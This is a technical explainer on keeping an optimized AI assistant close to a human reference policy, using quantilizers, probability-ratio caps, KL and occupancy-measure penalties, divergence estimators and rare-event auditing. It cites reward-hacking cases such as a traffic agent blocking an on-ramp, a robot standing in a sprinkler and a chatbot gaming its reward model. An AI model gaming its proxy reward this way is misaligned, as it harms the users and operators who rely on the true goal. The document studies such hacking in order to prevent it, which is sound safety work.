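A cap restricts good rare behavior as much as bad. If clerks find an excellent way to settle a dispute in one case out of 10,000, an assistant with a cap of 100 can use it in at most 1% of cases. Harmless changes in wording also count toward the cap. The largest log ratio is at least as big as the average, so an assistant whose average log ratio is 10 nats must be at least 22,000 times as likely as the clerks to give at least one particular response, even if it has only become slightly warmer in tone.

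### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer takes a reference distribution, a score and a fraction $q$. It ranks the possible actions by expected score and collects them from the top until their total reference probability reaches $q$. It then samples from those actions in proportion to their reference probabilities.

Suppose clerks respond to a disputed claim in one of four ways. In descending order of score, they call the customer in 4% of cases, pay at once in 16%, ask for more evidence in 30% and refuse in 50%. With $q = 0.1$, the assistant samples from the top-scoring 10% of the clerks' responses, which consists of 4 percentage points of calls and 6 of immediate payments. It therefore calls in 40% of disputes and pays at once in 60%. Calls are 10 times as common as among clerks and immediate payments are 3.75 times as common, so neither increase exceeds the cap of $1/q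 = 10$.

The safety guarantee follows from this cap. Let $c(a)$ be any cost of action $a$ that is never negative. Then

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{h(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a h(a)\,c(a),$$

so the expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the reference's. Nobody has to know what the cost is or include it in the score. If each misdirected payment costs the company $10,000, clerks lose a cent per case on average this way, and a top-1% quantilizer loses at most a dollar.

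MIRI summarizes Taylor's result as showing that quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep expected cost low. More exactly, suppose a policy's expected cost must be at most $1/q$ times the reference's for every possible cost function. Because a cost function can put all the cost on any single action, no action can be more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the reference. The policy with the highest expected score under this cap is the quantilizer, which gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, until the probabilities sum to 1. If the limit is on KL divergence instead, exponential reweighting gives the highest expected score.

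A policy that combines human-likeness and score in another way can lose this protection. The forum post *When to use quantilization* considers an agent that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of the two. Clerks might send even an ordinary 100-token reply with probability only $e^{-100}$, because they could say the same thing in so many other ways. An agent that always sends that reply makes it $e^{100}$ times as likely, and if the reply contains an outdated phone number, every customer receives it.

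### When the guarantee weakens

The proof requires a cost that is never negative. Carey extended it to cases where people also do some good that the score doesn't measure. Suppose this hidden good is worth at most $b$ per case, and that the hidden effects of the clerks' behavior, good and bad together, average no worse than a loss of $k$. Then the quantilizer's average hidden loss can be as high as

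$$\frac{k + (1-q)\,b}{q}.$$

With $k$ at one cent and no hidden good, the top-1% quantilizer loses at most a dollar per case. If clerks can do up to a dollar's worth of hidden good in a case, perhaps by noticing billing errors, the limit rises to $100. This is because the good they do in some cases may offset larger losses in others, and the quantilizer could make those losses 100 times as likely while dropping the good that offset them. MIRI similarly warns that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very good or very bad results.

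Carey shows that if hidden good is unlimited but hidden losses are limited, either plain imitation or plain optimization gives the best guarantee. If both are unlimited, only imitation gives any guarantee. The refund assistant seems closer to Taylor's original setting, because a mistaken payment can cost far more than an unusually thoughtful reply can earn.

The guarantee also helps with choosing $q$, since a smaller fraction raises both the expected score and the possible hidden cost. Suppose the score measures value in dollars and is normally distributed across the clerks' cases with a standard deviation of one dollar. The top 10% of cases average $1.75 above the mean, with a hidden cost of at most 10 cents. The top 2.5% average $2.34 above the mean, with a hidden cost of at most 40 cents, which is roughly the best guaranteed result. The top 0.1% average $3.37 above the mean, but the hidden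 cost could be $10, so the guarantee is worse than for plain imitation. If the score barely varies between cases, there is little to gain from selecting the top ones, and imitation gives the best guarantee.

A commenter on *When to use quantilization* compared the method to grading teachers pass or fail on their students' test scores instead of paying them in proportion to the scores. The reply compared a quantilizer to choosing at random among the teachers above a threshold, which works best if the pool contains a limited amount of "counterfeit performance". There may be no such limit if every teacher already teaches to the test as far as possible, or if a company's clerks already inflate their ratings.

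### Best-of-n compared with a quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling has a ratio cap of $n$, and its KL divergence follows from a short calculation. Give each reply a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, the share of the reference's replies that score below it, and assume no ties. The best of $n$ draws has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which happens with probability $u^n$. So a reply at rank $u$ becomes $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely, and only replies at the very top reach the full factor of $n$. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over what best-of-n produces gives

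$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Ties can only lower the divergence. The formula gives 0.193 nats for two draws, but the divergence for the clerks' opening line was 0.131 nats because the two draws are the same half the time.

The best of 100 draws and the top-1% quantilizer have the same ratio cap. Each can make a rare event at most 100 times as common as it is under the reference, so they protect against it equally well. The best-of-100 policy stays closer to the reference on average, with a KL divergence of 3.6 nats instead of 4.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 49 instead of 99. The quantilizer scores slightly higher, as Taylor's optimality result implies. Its average reply ranks above 99.5% of the reference's replies, compared with 99.0% for the best of 100.

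### What an optimizer does under a total-variation limit

Limiting total variation from the reference policy to 5% means that no event's probability can change by more than five percentage points. Cohen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that this kind of limit works badly on an optimizer, even when the reference is a perfect copy of trustworthy people. Under such a limit, the policy with the highest expected score makes only the score-maximizing actions more likely.

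To see why, suppose the policy had raised the probability of an action that doesn't maximize the score. Moving a little of that extra probability to a sequence of score-maximizing actions would raise the expected score. The policy would stay within the limit, because removing the extra probability brings it closer to the reference, and adding it elsewhere moves it away by no more than the same amount. So the original policy can't have been the best.

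For example, suppose clerks pay the correct sum in 90% of cases, refuse in 10% and never pay twice. Correct payments score 0.8, refusals 0.1 and double payments 1. Under a total-variation limit of 0.05, the best-scoring policy moves five percentage points from refusals to double payments. It moves none to correct payments, although they score almost as well, because each point moved uses the same amount of the limit wherever it goes.

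Under a KL limit or a ratio cap measured from the clerks themselves, double payments would stay at zero. This is why Cohen and colleagues consider KL the better choice when score-maximizing behavior is dangerous. The theorem describes the exact optimum, but real training may stop well before reaching it.

### Caps multiply over tokens and turns

A ratio cap that seems strict for one token can be very loose for a whole case, because the probability of a case is the product of its token probabilities. If every token can become at most 1.01 times as likely, a case of 1,000 tokens can become $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, times as likely. A one-in-a-million event could then occur in 2.1% of cases. To limit the increase for the whole case to a factor of 100, the cap per token would have to be about 1.0046, which would let the assistant raise a token's probability from 50% to only 50.2%.

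Choosing the best option at each step can have the same effect. Suppose a case contains 20 choices between two equally common phrasings, and the assistant always takes the better-scoring one. No single phrasing becomes more than twice as likely, but one sequence of 20 becomes $2^{20}$ times as likely, a little over a million. If that sequence led a customer to confirm the wrong account, clerks would produce the sequence in about one in a million cases, while the assistant would produce it every time. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this kind of compounding is one way that could happen.

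The company faces this problem if it uses best-of-n on individual messages. In a case with ten messages, taking the better of two drafts for every message allows a ratio of up to 1,024. To stay within a cap of 100, the assistant could choose between two drafts for at most six messages and would have to send its first draft for the rest. A misdirected payment that depended on only one message would become at most twice as common, but the company can't be sure in advance which messages matter.

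The cap doesn't compound in this way across cases. If every case has a ratio cap of 100, a million cases contain at most 100 misdirected payments on average, assuming customers bring the same kinds of cases as before. But a per-case cap protects much less against harm that comes from a combination of cases, such as emptying one account through a long series of small refunds.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training method, discourages large changes in token probabilities but doesn't cap them. It compares each token's new probability with its probability under the policy that generated the training text. Once the ratio leaves a set range, PPO's "clipped" objective gives no further credit for moving it in the direction that the reward favors. Training on other tokens can still move the ratio further. Cohen and colleagues set the range at 10% in their silent-teacher experiment.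 Even if every token stayed within that range, a message of 100 tokens could become almost 14,000 times as likely. The next round of training would then start from the new policy, so the increases could compound across rounds.

Li and colleagues argue that methods acting on one token at a time can't control the largest divergence in a sequence. For example, removing an outlying token from the training loss doesn't reduce the difference between the two policies. Their method excludes an entire response from the update if the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. It only checks contexts that occur in the sampled responses, so it can't establish a maximum over all contexts either.

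### Building the cap in

An audit can show that a policy exceeds a ratio cap but can hardly rule it out. The company can compute the ratio for each of 400 test cases, but the largest ratio it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum. For the assistant that types the 100-token string in one case in 10,000, the true maximum is about $e^{991}$, but if the string doesn't appear in the test, the largest ratio found would be about 1. Chi-squared and high-order Rényi divergences are also hard to estimate, because a single unseen case can account for nearly all of their value.

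It is easier to choose the assistant's behavior by a procedure that can't exceed the cap. For example, a program can draw 1,000 complete responses from the imitation model, rank them by score and pick one of the top ten at random. If an event has probability $p$ under the imitation model, it occurs in $1000p$ of the draws on average, and each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked. The event's final probability is therefore at most $100p$. This bound holds for every event, including ones nobody has thought of, and enforcing it doesn't require calculating any probabilities.

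The same reasoning applies to a filter that accepts a fraction $A$ of the imitation model's responses and rejects the rest. No response can become more than $1/A$ times as likely. The company can measure $A$ with a modest sample because acceptance is common. If the filter accepts 100 of 10,000 draws, the cap is about 100, with a sampling error of about 10%.

Exponential reweighting also caps the increase in probability when the score is bounded. With scores between 0 and 1, it can't make anything more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely, which is 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ and 55 for $\beta = 0.25$. This cap holds for the exact reweighted distribution over whole cases, but a network trained toward that distribution may not match it in some contexts.

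In a live conversation, the assistant can't draw 1,000 complete cases, because each one needs the customer's replies. It could instead keep a running product of its token ratios and limit each new token so that the product never exceeds 100. Once the product reaches 100, the assistant has to follow the imitation model for the rest of the case. Cohen and colleagues' agent kept a similar running total in nats, but it limited the KL divergence of the next token. That divergence is an average, so individual tokens could still become far more likely.

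All of these procedures cap the increase in probability relative to the imitation model, so if that model wrongly assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to double payments, a 100-fold cap permits them in up to 1% of cases.

Drawing hundreds of responses for every message also takes a lot of computation, so a developer may prefer to train a network that behaves like a quantilizer. One participant in a discussion published by the research organization Forethought says that how to do this is an open problem. Carey ranked recorded human episodes by proxy reward and trained networks to imitate the highest-ranked ones. Such a network only approximates the quantilizer, so its ratios can exceed the cap. For the hopping robot, Carey also averaged the movements the network predicted for each joint, which can produce a movement nobody had demonstrated.

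Carey's results didn't follow the theory closely. Taylor's guarantee applied only to video pinball, where the hidden reward had an upper limit, but the one clear gain over imitation was on the hopping robot. None of the experiments measured how much more likely the trained networks had made any particular behavior.

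## Comparing situations reached, actions taken and meanings expressed

A cap on probability ratios applies equally to a warmer greeting and a changed account number, since the assistant writes both more often than the clerks do. The company cares more about how a case turns out, so it can compare the situations the two policies reach, the actions they take there and what they tell customers. These can differ greatly even when action probabilities are close, or be almost the same when the probabilities are far apart.

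### Small steps toward a different place

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a simulated diabetes patient to show that small changes in actions can be dangerous. A controller sets the patient's insulin dose. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy reward puts weight on the cost of insulin. A controller trained on the proxy tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference controller, so their action probabilities are close. But the shortfall accumulates, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

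The paper also proves that a penalty on the average divergence between action distributions can't rule this out. The proof uses an agent that usually starts in a good situation but can move to a bad one and never return. Suppose the reference has a 1% chance of making that move at each step, and another policy has a 2% chance. Their action distributions differ by 0.004 nats at each step in the good situation and not at all in the bad one. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, the share of time in the good situation falls from a half to a third.

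Making the move rarer and the episode longer brings the divergence per step arbitrarily close to zero, while the shares of time stay about the same. So however a developer scales such a penalty, there is an environment where a policy improves the penalized score but lowers the true reward.

The second policy spends 50 steps in the good situation on average, and the divergence over those steps totals about 0.2 nats. This total stays near 0.2 even as the divergence at each step shrinks. The theorem is therefore a reason not to average over steps, but it isn't an objection to the trajectory KL.

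### What an occupancy measure counts

An occupancy measure describes where a policy spends its time. For a situation $s$ and an action $a$, Laidlaw and colleagues define it as

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left(p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \cdots\right),$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in that situation and takes that action at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values sum to 1. For refund cases, which are short, the company could weight all steps equally and use plain shares of time.

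A policy's average reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of its occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ times the reward. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same average reward for any reward that depends only on the current situation and action, including rewards no one has specified.

If a situation is defined as the entire transcript so far, the occupancy measure adds almost no information beyond the token probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for a language model that only writes text, the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the per-token KLs. The same holds when customers reply, as long as the situation includes their replies.

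The occupancy measure becomes useful when the company describes situations by a few features, such as whether the customer has confirmed their identity, whether the payment screen is open and whose account is on it. Merging transcripts this way cannot raise the KL divergence, so the occupancy KL is never larger than the trajectory KL. The advantage is that changes of wording no longer count. But the company has to choose the right features. If none records whose account receives the money, the measure can't distinguish a misdirected payment from a correct one.

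Occupancy measures also don't show which steps belong to the same case. If the assistant spends 1% of its steps on the payment screen, it may be spending a little time there in every case, or it may be stuck there throughout one case in 100.

### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

The company can't read occupancy probabilities off the assistant the way it can read token probabilities. It can estimate their ratio by training a discriminator, a network that tries to tell which policy produced a given situation and action. The network outputs a number $d(s,a)$, and training minimizes

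$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\ln(1+e^{-d(s,a)})\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_h}\left[\ln(1+e^{d(s,a)})\right],$$

where $\mu_h$ is the reference's occupancy measure. Setting the derivative to zero for one situation and action gives $e^{d} = \mu_\pi/\mu_h$, so a perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio. Averaging $d$ over the improved policy's steps gives the KL divergence, and averaging $e^d - 1$ gives the chi-squared divergence.

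Suppose the assistant spends 2% of its steps paying customers whose identity it hasn't confirmed, while clerks spend 0.1% of theirs. The ideal output on these steps is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. They contribute 0.06 to the KL divergence and 0.38 to the chi-squared divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues use this estimate in a training method called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO. Each round collects episodes from both policies, updates the discriminator, and lowers the reward for situations and actions that occur more often under the improved policy than under the reference. The improved policy then trains on the adjusted rewards. In the glucose environment, the discriminator's outputs closely matched the exact log ratios.

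Some adjustments that keep the method stable make it unsuitable for finding rare events. The chi-squared estimate leaves out the most extreme 1% of values at each end. If the assistant spent 0.5% of its steps in a situation that accounts for one in a million of the clerks' steps, the true contribution to the chi-squared divergence would be about 25, and the trimmed estimate could omit all of it. Trimming makes sense in training, where one extreme value can spoil an update, but an audit should keep these values and have someone examine the steps that produced them.

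### A score that agrees with the truth on familiar behavior

To explain when staying close to a reference policy helps, Laidlaw and colleagues start from how people choose proxy rewards. Designers pick a proxy because it correlates with what they want in behavior they have seen. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes among ordinary drivers. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the situations the reference policy reaches and the actions it takes there. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference.

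Write $J(\pi, R)$ for a policy's average true reward, $J(\pi, \tilde R)$ for its average proxy reward, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference $h$. Theorem 5.1 states that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(h,R)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(h,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi, \mu_h)}\right),$$

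provided the improved policy never takes an action in a situation where the reference has zero probability of doing so.

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. The proxy minus $r$ times the true reward then has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can change the average of any quantity by at most the square root of the product of its variance and the chi-squared divergence. This limits how much of the proxy's gain can be false.

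Suppose customer ratings have a correlation of $r = 0.8$ with what the company wants, and the assistant raises the average rating by half a standard deviation. If the chi-squared divergence is 0.36, the true reward rises by at least 0.175 standard deviations. If the divergence is 1, the lower bound falls to $-0.125$, so the assistant could be worse than the clerks. The bound is positive only when the proxy gain exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the square root of the divergence, and the paper proves that in some environments no policy can meet this condition, even though a better policy exists.

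Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the bound by calculating the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. With a divergence of 0.36, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.175 to 0.20. They report that training against this worst case gives better worst-case returns than ORPO. They also explain that the condition on new behavior is necessary because the correlation is an average over what the reference does, so the true reward for anything the reference never does could be arbitrarily bad.

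A proxy can also correlate highly with the true reward and still miss rare losses. Suppose a misdirected payment lowers the true reward by 100 standard deviations of the ordinary score and happens in one in a million of the clerks' decisions. A proxy that ignores these payments still has a correlation of 0.995 with the true reward. If the assistant makes them in 1% of its decisions, the average true reward falls by about one standard deviation while the proxy stays the same. The chi-squared divergence is about 100, large enough for the theorem to allow for this loss, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats.

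### Training with an occupancy penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in four settings besides the glucose controller. In a traffic simulation, the true reward was a short average commute and the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, a car on the on-ramp learned to stop permanently, which let highway traffic flow quickly but left the cars behind it stuck. In a pandemic simulation, the policy chose lockdown levels, and the proxy left out the political consequences of some decisions. In a small gridworld, a robot was supposed to water tomatoes but could instead stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato appeared to be watered. In the fourth setting, they trained a chatbot on a small reward model's scores and judged it by a larger reward model's scores.

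Some of the references only loosely represented human behavior. The traffic reference imitated a standard mathematical model of human drivers, and the glucose reference imitated a control algorithm. The pandemic reference drew partly on what governments had done.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the penalty strength that worked best for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

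| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as action KL | 6.86 |
| Occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as action chi-squared | 9.17 |
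| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Every kind of penalty prevented the worst hacking. The choice between penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy mattered most for glucose, where action penalties gave no improvement over the reference and occupancy penalties achieved most of the gain from training on the true reward. The differences in the traffic simulation were small. These occupancy penalties counted situations and actions together. Penalties that counted only situations did even better on the pandemic task but worse than action penalties on traffic, so the advantage of occupancy penalties depends on what the measure includes.

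Chi-squared usually did somewhat better than KL, and its results for the chatbot were more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained chatbots with the reference, the five chi-squared runs won 52% to 54% of comparisons. The KL runs won 12% to 54%, because one of them hacked the reward.

The researchers chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a company wouldn't have. Occupancy penalties generally worked over a wider range of strengths, but the situation-and-action version scored −113.3, well below the reference, at the strongest setting tested for glucose. By Theorem 5.1, a policy that exactly maximized that penalized score couldn't have done worse than the reference, so the loss must have come from imperfect training or errors in the estimated divergence.

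### When the hack is closer than the improvement

A distance penalty works best when the improvement people want is closer to the reference than the hack is. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how often an occupancy penalty can separate the two in four gridworlds. For each they trained a safe policy in a version without the hack, a hacking policy on the observed reward, and an intended policy on the true reward. They then scored all three by

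$$\text{observed reward} - \lambda \times \text{occupancy divergence from the safe policy}$$

and checked whether any penalty weight $\lambda > 0$ ranked the intended policy above both of the others.

Suppose the safe policy earns 0 at a distance of 0, the intended policy earns 10 at a distance of 5, and the hacking policy earns 30 at a distance of 8. The intended policy beats the safe one only if $\lambda$ is below 2 and beats the hacking one only if $\lambda$ is above 6.7, so no weight makes it beat both.

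The results depended on how the researchers turned learned action values into probabilities. "Softmax" gives higher-valued actions more probability, and "mostly greedy" takes the highest-valued action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed.

| Policy type | Divergence | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
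|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy | Square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In the rocks-and-diamonds world, a switch changed the reward for pushing rocks from −1 point to 10. No weight worked, because any weight strong enough to make the hack unattractive also made the safe policy score higher than the intended one.

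Opryshko and colleagues compared finished policies but didn't train any with the penalty. Training could have found a fourth policy, between the safe and intended ones, that improved on the safe policy without hacking. They also propose an alternative method, which predicts how learning from a new experience would change the policy and rejects the experience if the resulting policy looks worse by the agent's current estimates.

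Both studies include a tomato-watering task but reach opposite results, probably because their reference policies differ. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random, so improving it mostly meant removing the random actions. Opryshko and colleagues started from a policy that had learned in a different version of the world. The refund company's situation is closer to the first, easier case if it wants the assistant to handle cases as the best clerks do, and closer to the second if it wants methods no clerk has used.

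### Separating meaning from wording

For a language model, the company can divide the KL divergence into a part for what the assistant does and a part for how it words it. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, group all the outputs that carry out the same operation and add up their probabilities. Let $A$ be the class that an output belongs to, and write $\pi_A$ and $h_A$ for the class probabilities under the two policies. The KL divergence then splits as it did earlier for cases with and without a misdirected payment:

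$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, h) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_A, h_A) + \sum_a \pi_A(a)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid a),\, h(\cdot \mid a)\big).$$

The first term measures changes in what the assistant does. The sum measures changes in wording among outputs that do the same thing.

Suppose clerks approve an invalid claim in 0.01% of cases and the assistant does so in 1%. If nothing else changes, the difference between the classes is

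$$0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{0.0001} + 0.99 \ln \frac{0.99}{0.9999} = 0.036 \text{ nats}.$$

Suppose the assistant also writes in a slightly different style, which adds 0.05 nats per token, or 10 nats over a 200-token reply. The increase in invalid claims the company pays, from 100 to 10,000 in a million cases, then accounts for less than half a percent of the total divergence. A KL budget of 5 nats would rule out the harmless change of style but allow the wrongful approvals.

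A score that depends only on the action doesn't reward the policy for diverging from human wording. Satisfaction ratings do depend on wording, so the company should expect a large wording term, and its size isn't evidence of danger.

The classes have to be strict. Mu and colleagues count two outputs as the same action only if the software executes the same operation for both, so payments to accounts 4417 and 4471 belong in different classes. Outputs the software can't interpret need their own class, because discarding them would change the policy being measured.

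Software can sort tool calls exactly, but a person or another model has to judge what a message to the customer means. Sorting mistakes make policies look more alike. If a judge wrongly labels one valid outcome in 1,000 as a wrongful approval, wrongful approvals appear to increase tenfold instead of a hundredfold, and the measured divergence falls from 0.036 to 0.015 nats.

The comparison also has to use the prompt and tools that customers will encounter. Mu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on simple web tasks, then reversed the order of the fields in its description of the page. The best action in every situation stayed the same, but the model's most probable action changed in 52% of situations, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. A company that tests the assistant in an interface with a different layout may therefore measure different behavior from what customers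 see.

Another test compared a frozen 9-billion-parameter model with a stronger one under five sets of coding tools, sorting outputs into shared categories such as inspecting files, running commands and planning. The estimated loss from differences in action preferences tended to be higher where the smaller model was less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.7. Under the tools with the largest total loss, the difference per decision was moderate, but the model made nearly three times as many calls as it did under the tools with the smallest total loss. The evidence is limited because the test covered only five sets of tools and the estimates were based on three tasks. The stronger model also stood in for the best possible policy, not for people.

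### Embeddings, MAUVE and classifiers

When a developer can't write down classes of meaning, they can compare samples of text with a learned model. Most such measures begin with embeddings. An encoder network turns each transcript into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The simplest comparison takes the distance between the average human embedding and the average assistant embedding. The Fréchet distance also compares how the embeddings are spread around their averages:

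$$\lVert m_1 - m_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(S_1 + S_2 - 2(S_1 S_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the averages, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the covariance matrices, and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal.

Embeddings can place "Your refund is on its way" close to "We've sent your money back", which token KL can't do. But averaging embeddings hides rare events. If each embedding has length 1, two of them are at most 2 apart, so raising wrongful approvals from 0.01% to 1% moves the average by at most 0.02. Two samples of 5,000 transcripts from the same clerks could differ by that much by chance. The actual shift would be far smaller, since a transcript that approves an invalid claim reads much like one that approves a valid claim. Changing one digit of an account number also hardly affects an embedding.

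MAUVE, which Krishna Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares whole distributions of text. It embeds human and model texts, groups them all into clusters, and counts what share of each set falls into each cluster. Call these shares $P$ for the human texts and $Q$ for the model's. MAUVE mixes them in every proportion, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, and plots the points

$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,\,R_\lambda)},\ e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P,\,R_\lambda)}\right),$$

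where $c$ is a scaling constant, usually 5. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is 1 when the shares are identical and approaches 0 when they have nothing in common. Comparing each set with a mixture keeps the result finite even if one set has a cluster that the other lacks.

Even if the clustering put all wrongful approvals in their own cluster, an increase in their rate from 0.01% to 1% would lower the score only from 1 to about 0.999. The increase adds 0.036 nats of KL divergence, but with 5,000 texts on each side and 500 clusters, two samples from the same source would have a KL divergence of about 0.1 nats by chance. If the wrongful approvals shared clusters with ordinary ones, the score might not change at all.

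A human-or-machine classifier learns from labeled transcripts to tell clerks from the assistant. It works like the discriminator for occupancy measures, but its input is usually the text of a whole case. With equal numbers of each kind, the best possible accuracy is 50% plus half the total variation distance. If only the rate of wrongful approvals increased, that maximum would be 50.5%. A test on 10,000 transcripts has a standard error of half a percentage point, so the result would be hard to tell from guessing. The change of style, with 10 nats spread evenly over the tokens, would allow an accuracy of almost 99%.

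A classifier may therefore be near-perfect only because the assistant uses more exclamation marks, and one that does no better than chance doesn't show that the assistant is safe. The company can make the test more useful by replacing the wording with a list of actions, such as which checks the assistant made, how much it paid and to whom. It should then read the cases that the classifier most confidently attributes to the assistant, since a few alarming cases barely affect overall accuracy.

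### Measuring driving in its own terms

In physical tasks, developers can measure behavior with quantities people already use to describe it. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) describes HR-PPO, a method that trains simulated drivers to reach a goal, with a small penalty for departing from a model that imitates human driving. The imitation model learned from about 30 minutes of recorded driving in 200 traffic scenes. The penalty used KL(human, improved), the direction that mainly discourages a policy from dropping human actions. Each training scene contained many copies of the same driver.

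The paper compares the resulting policy with pure imitation and with PPO without a human penalty. The similarity figures below measure average differences from recorded human driving. Collision figures are given separately for scenes where every car used the trained policy and scenes where only one car did, while the others replayed recorded human driving.

| Measurement | Pure imitation | HR-PPO | Plain PPO |
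|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement from the human path | 0.31 | 0.54 | 1.32 |
| Speed error | 0.84 | 1.82 | 5.07 |
| Steering error | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Same action as the human | 5.61% | 3.25% | 0.20% |
| Goals reached among copies | 50.2% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Collisions among copies | 14.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Collisions among recorded people | 12.0% | 10.1% | 24.2% |
| Collisions among recorded people, new scenes | 14.4% | 14.7% | 27.3% |

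HR-PPO chose from 651 combinations of steering and acceleration, and its choice exactly matched the human's only 3.25% of the time. But its steering error was the same as pure imitation's to two decimal places, and its path was much closer to the human's than plain PPO's was. Many different sequences of small control inputs take a car to nearly the same place, so the exact-match rate greatly overstates how much HR-PPO's driving differed from the human's.

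Plain PPO and HR-PPO reached their goals equally often when driving among copies of themselves, so they would have seemed to drive alike if judged by success rate alone. When they drove among recorded human drivers instead, plain PPO's collision rate rose from 4.0% to 24.2%, while HR-PPO's rose from 3.0% to 10.1%.

Greater similarity to people didn't always mean safer driving. Pure imitation was closest to the human recordings on every measure, but it reached only half its goals and collided about as often as HR-PPO in new scenes. The recordings contained errors, and replaying the recorded actions took the car off the road more than 12% of the time, compared with about 3.5% for HR-PPO in the training scenes. Similarity scores could not have shown that HR-PPO did better by departing from the recordings where they were wrong.

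The recorded drivers also couldn't react to the simulated car, so some collisions might not have happened with drivers who could. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that only testing the policy with human drivers can show whether it is compatible with them.

Averaging even these practical measurements can hide failures in harder cases. More than 70% of the recorded paths crossed no other vehicle's path, so the overall collision rate mostly reflected easy driving. On paths that crossed at least one other, plain PPO collided between 40% and 65% of the time when driving among recorded human drivers, while HR-PPO's collision rate stayed fairly steady as the number of crossings grew. The refund company could likewise count skipped identity checks separately for cases where the customer asks to be paid into a new account.

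## Estimating how often rare events occur

Clerks skip the identity check about once in 1,000 cases, so several thousand cases are enough to count skipped checks. They misdirect a payment only about once in a million cases. A test of ordinary size will probably contain no misdirected payments, even if the assistant misdirects them far more often than clerks do. A KL budget or a ratio cap gives only an upper limit on the assistant's rate, so the company has to count misdirected payments to find the rate itself.

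### From an event to an interval

Counting rare events starts with a definition that two auditors would apply in the same way. They could easily disagree about whether an assistant "paid the wrong person", but they would rarely disagree about whether "money reached an account that did not belong to the claimant, according to bank records 60 days later". The definition also needs a unit, such as a message or a case. If each case has ten messages, an assistant that makes the mistake in one message out of 100,000 makes it in about one case out of 10,000.

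The company then fixes the mix of situations, because the rate depends on that mix as well as on the assistant. Suppose 1% of customers ask for payment into a new account, and payments are misdirected only in those cases. If testers include the request in half of the test cases, the measured rate will be 50 times the real one. Oversampling risky cases is efficient, as long as the company divides the number of events found in them by 50.

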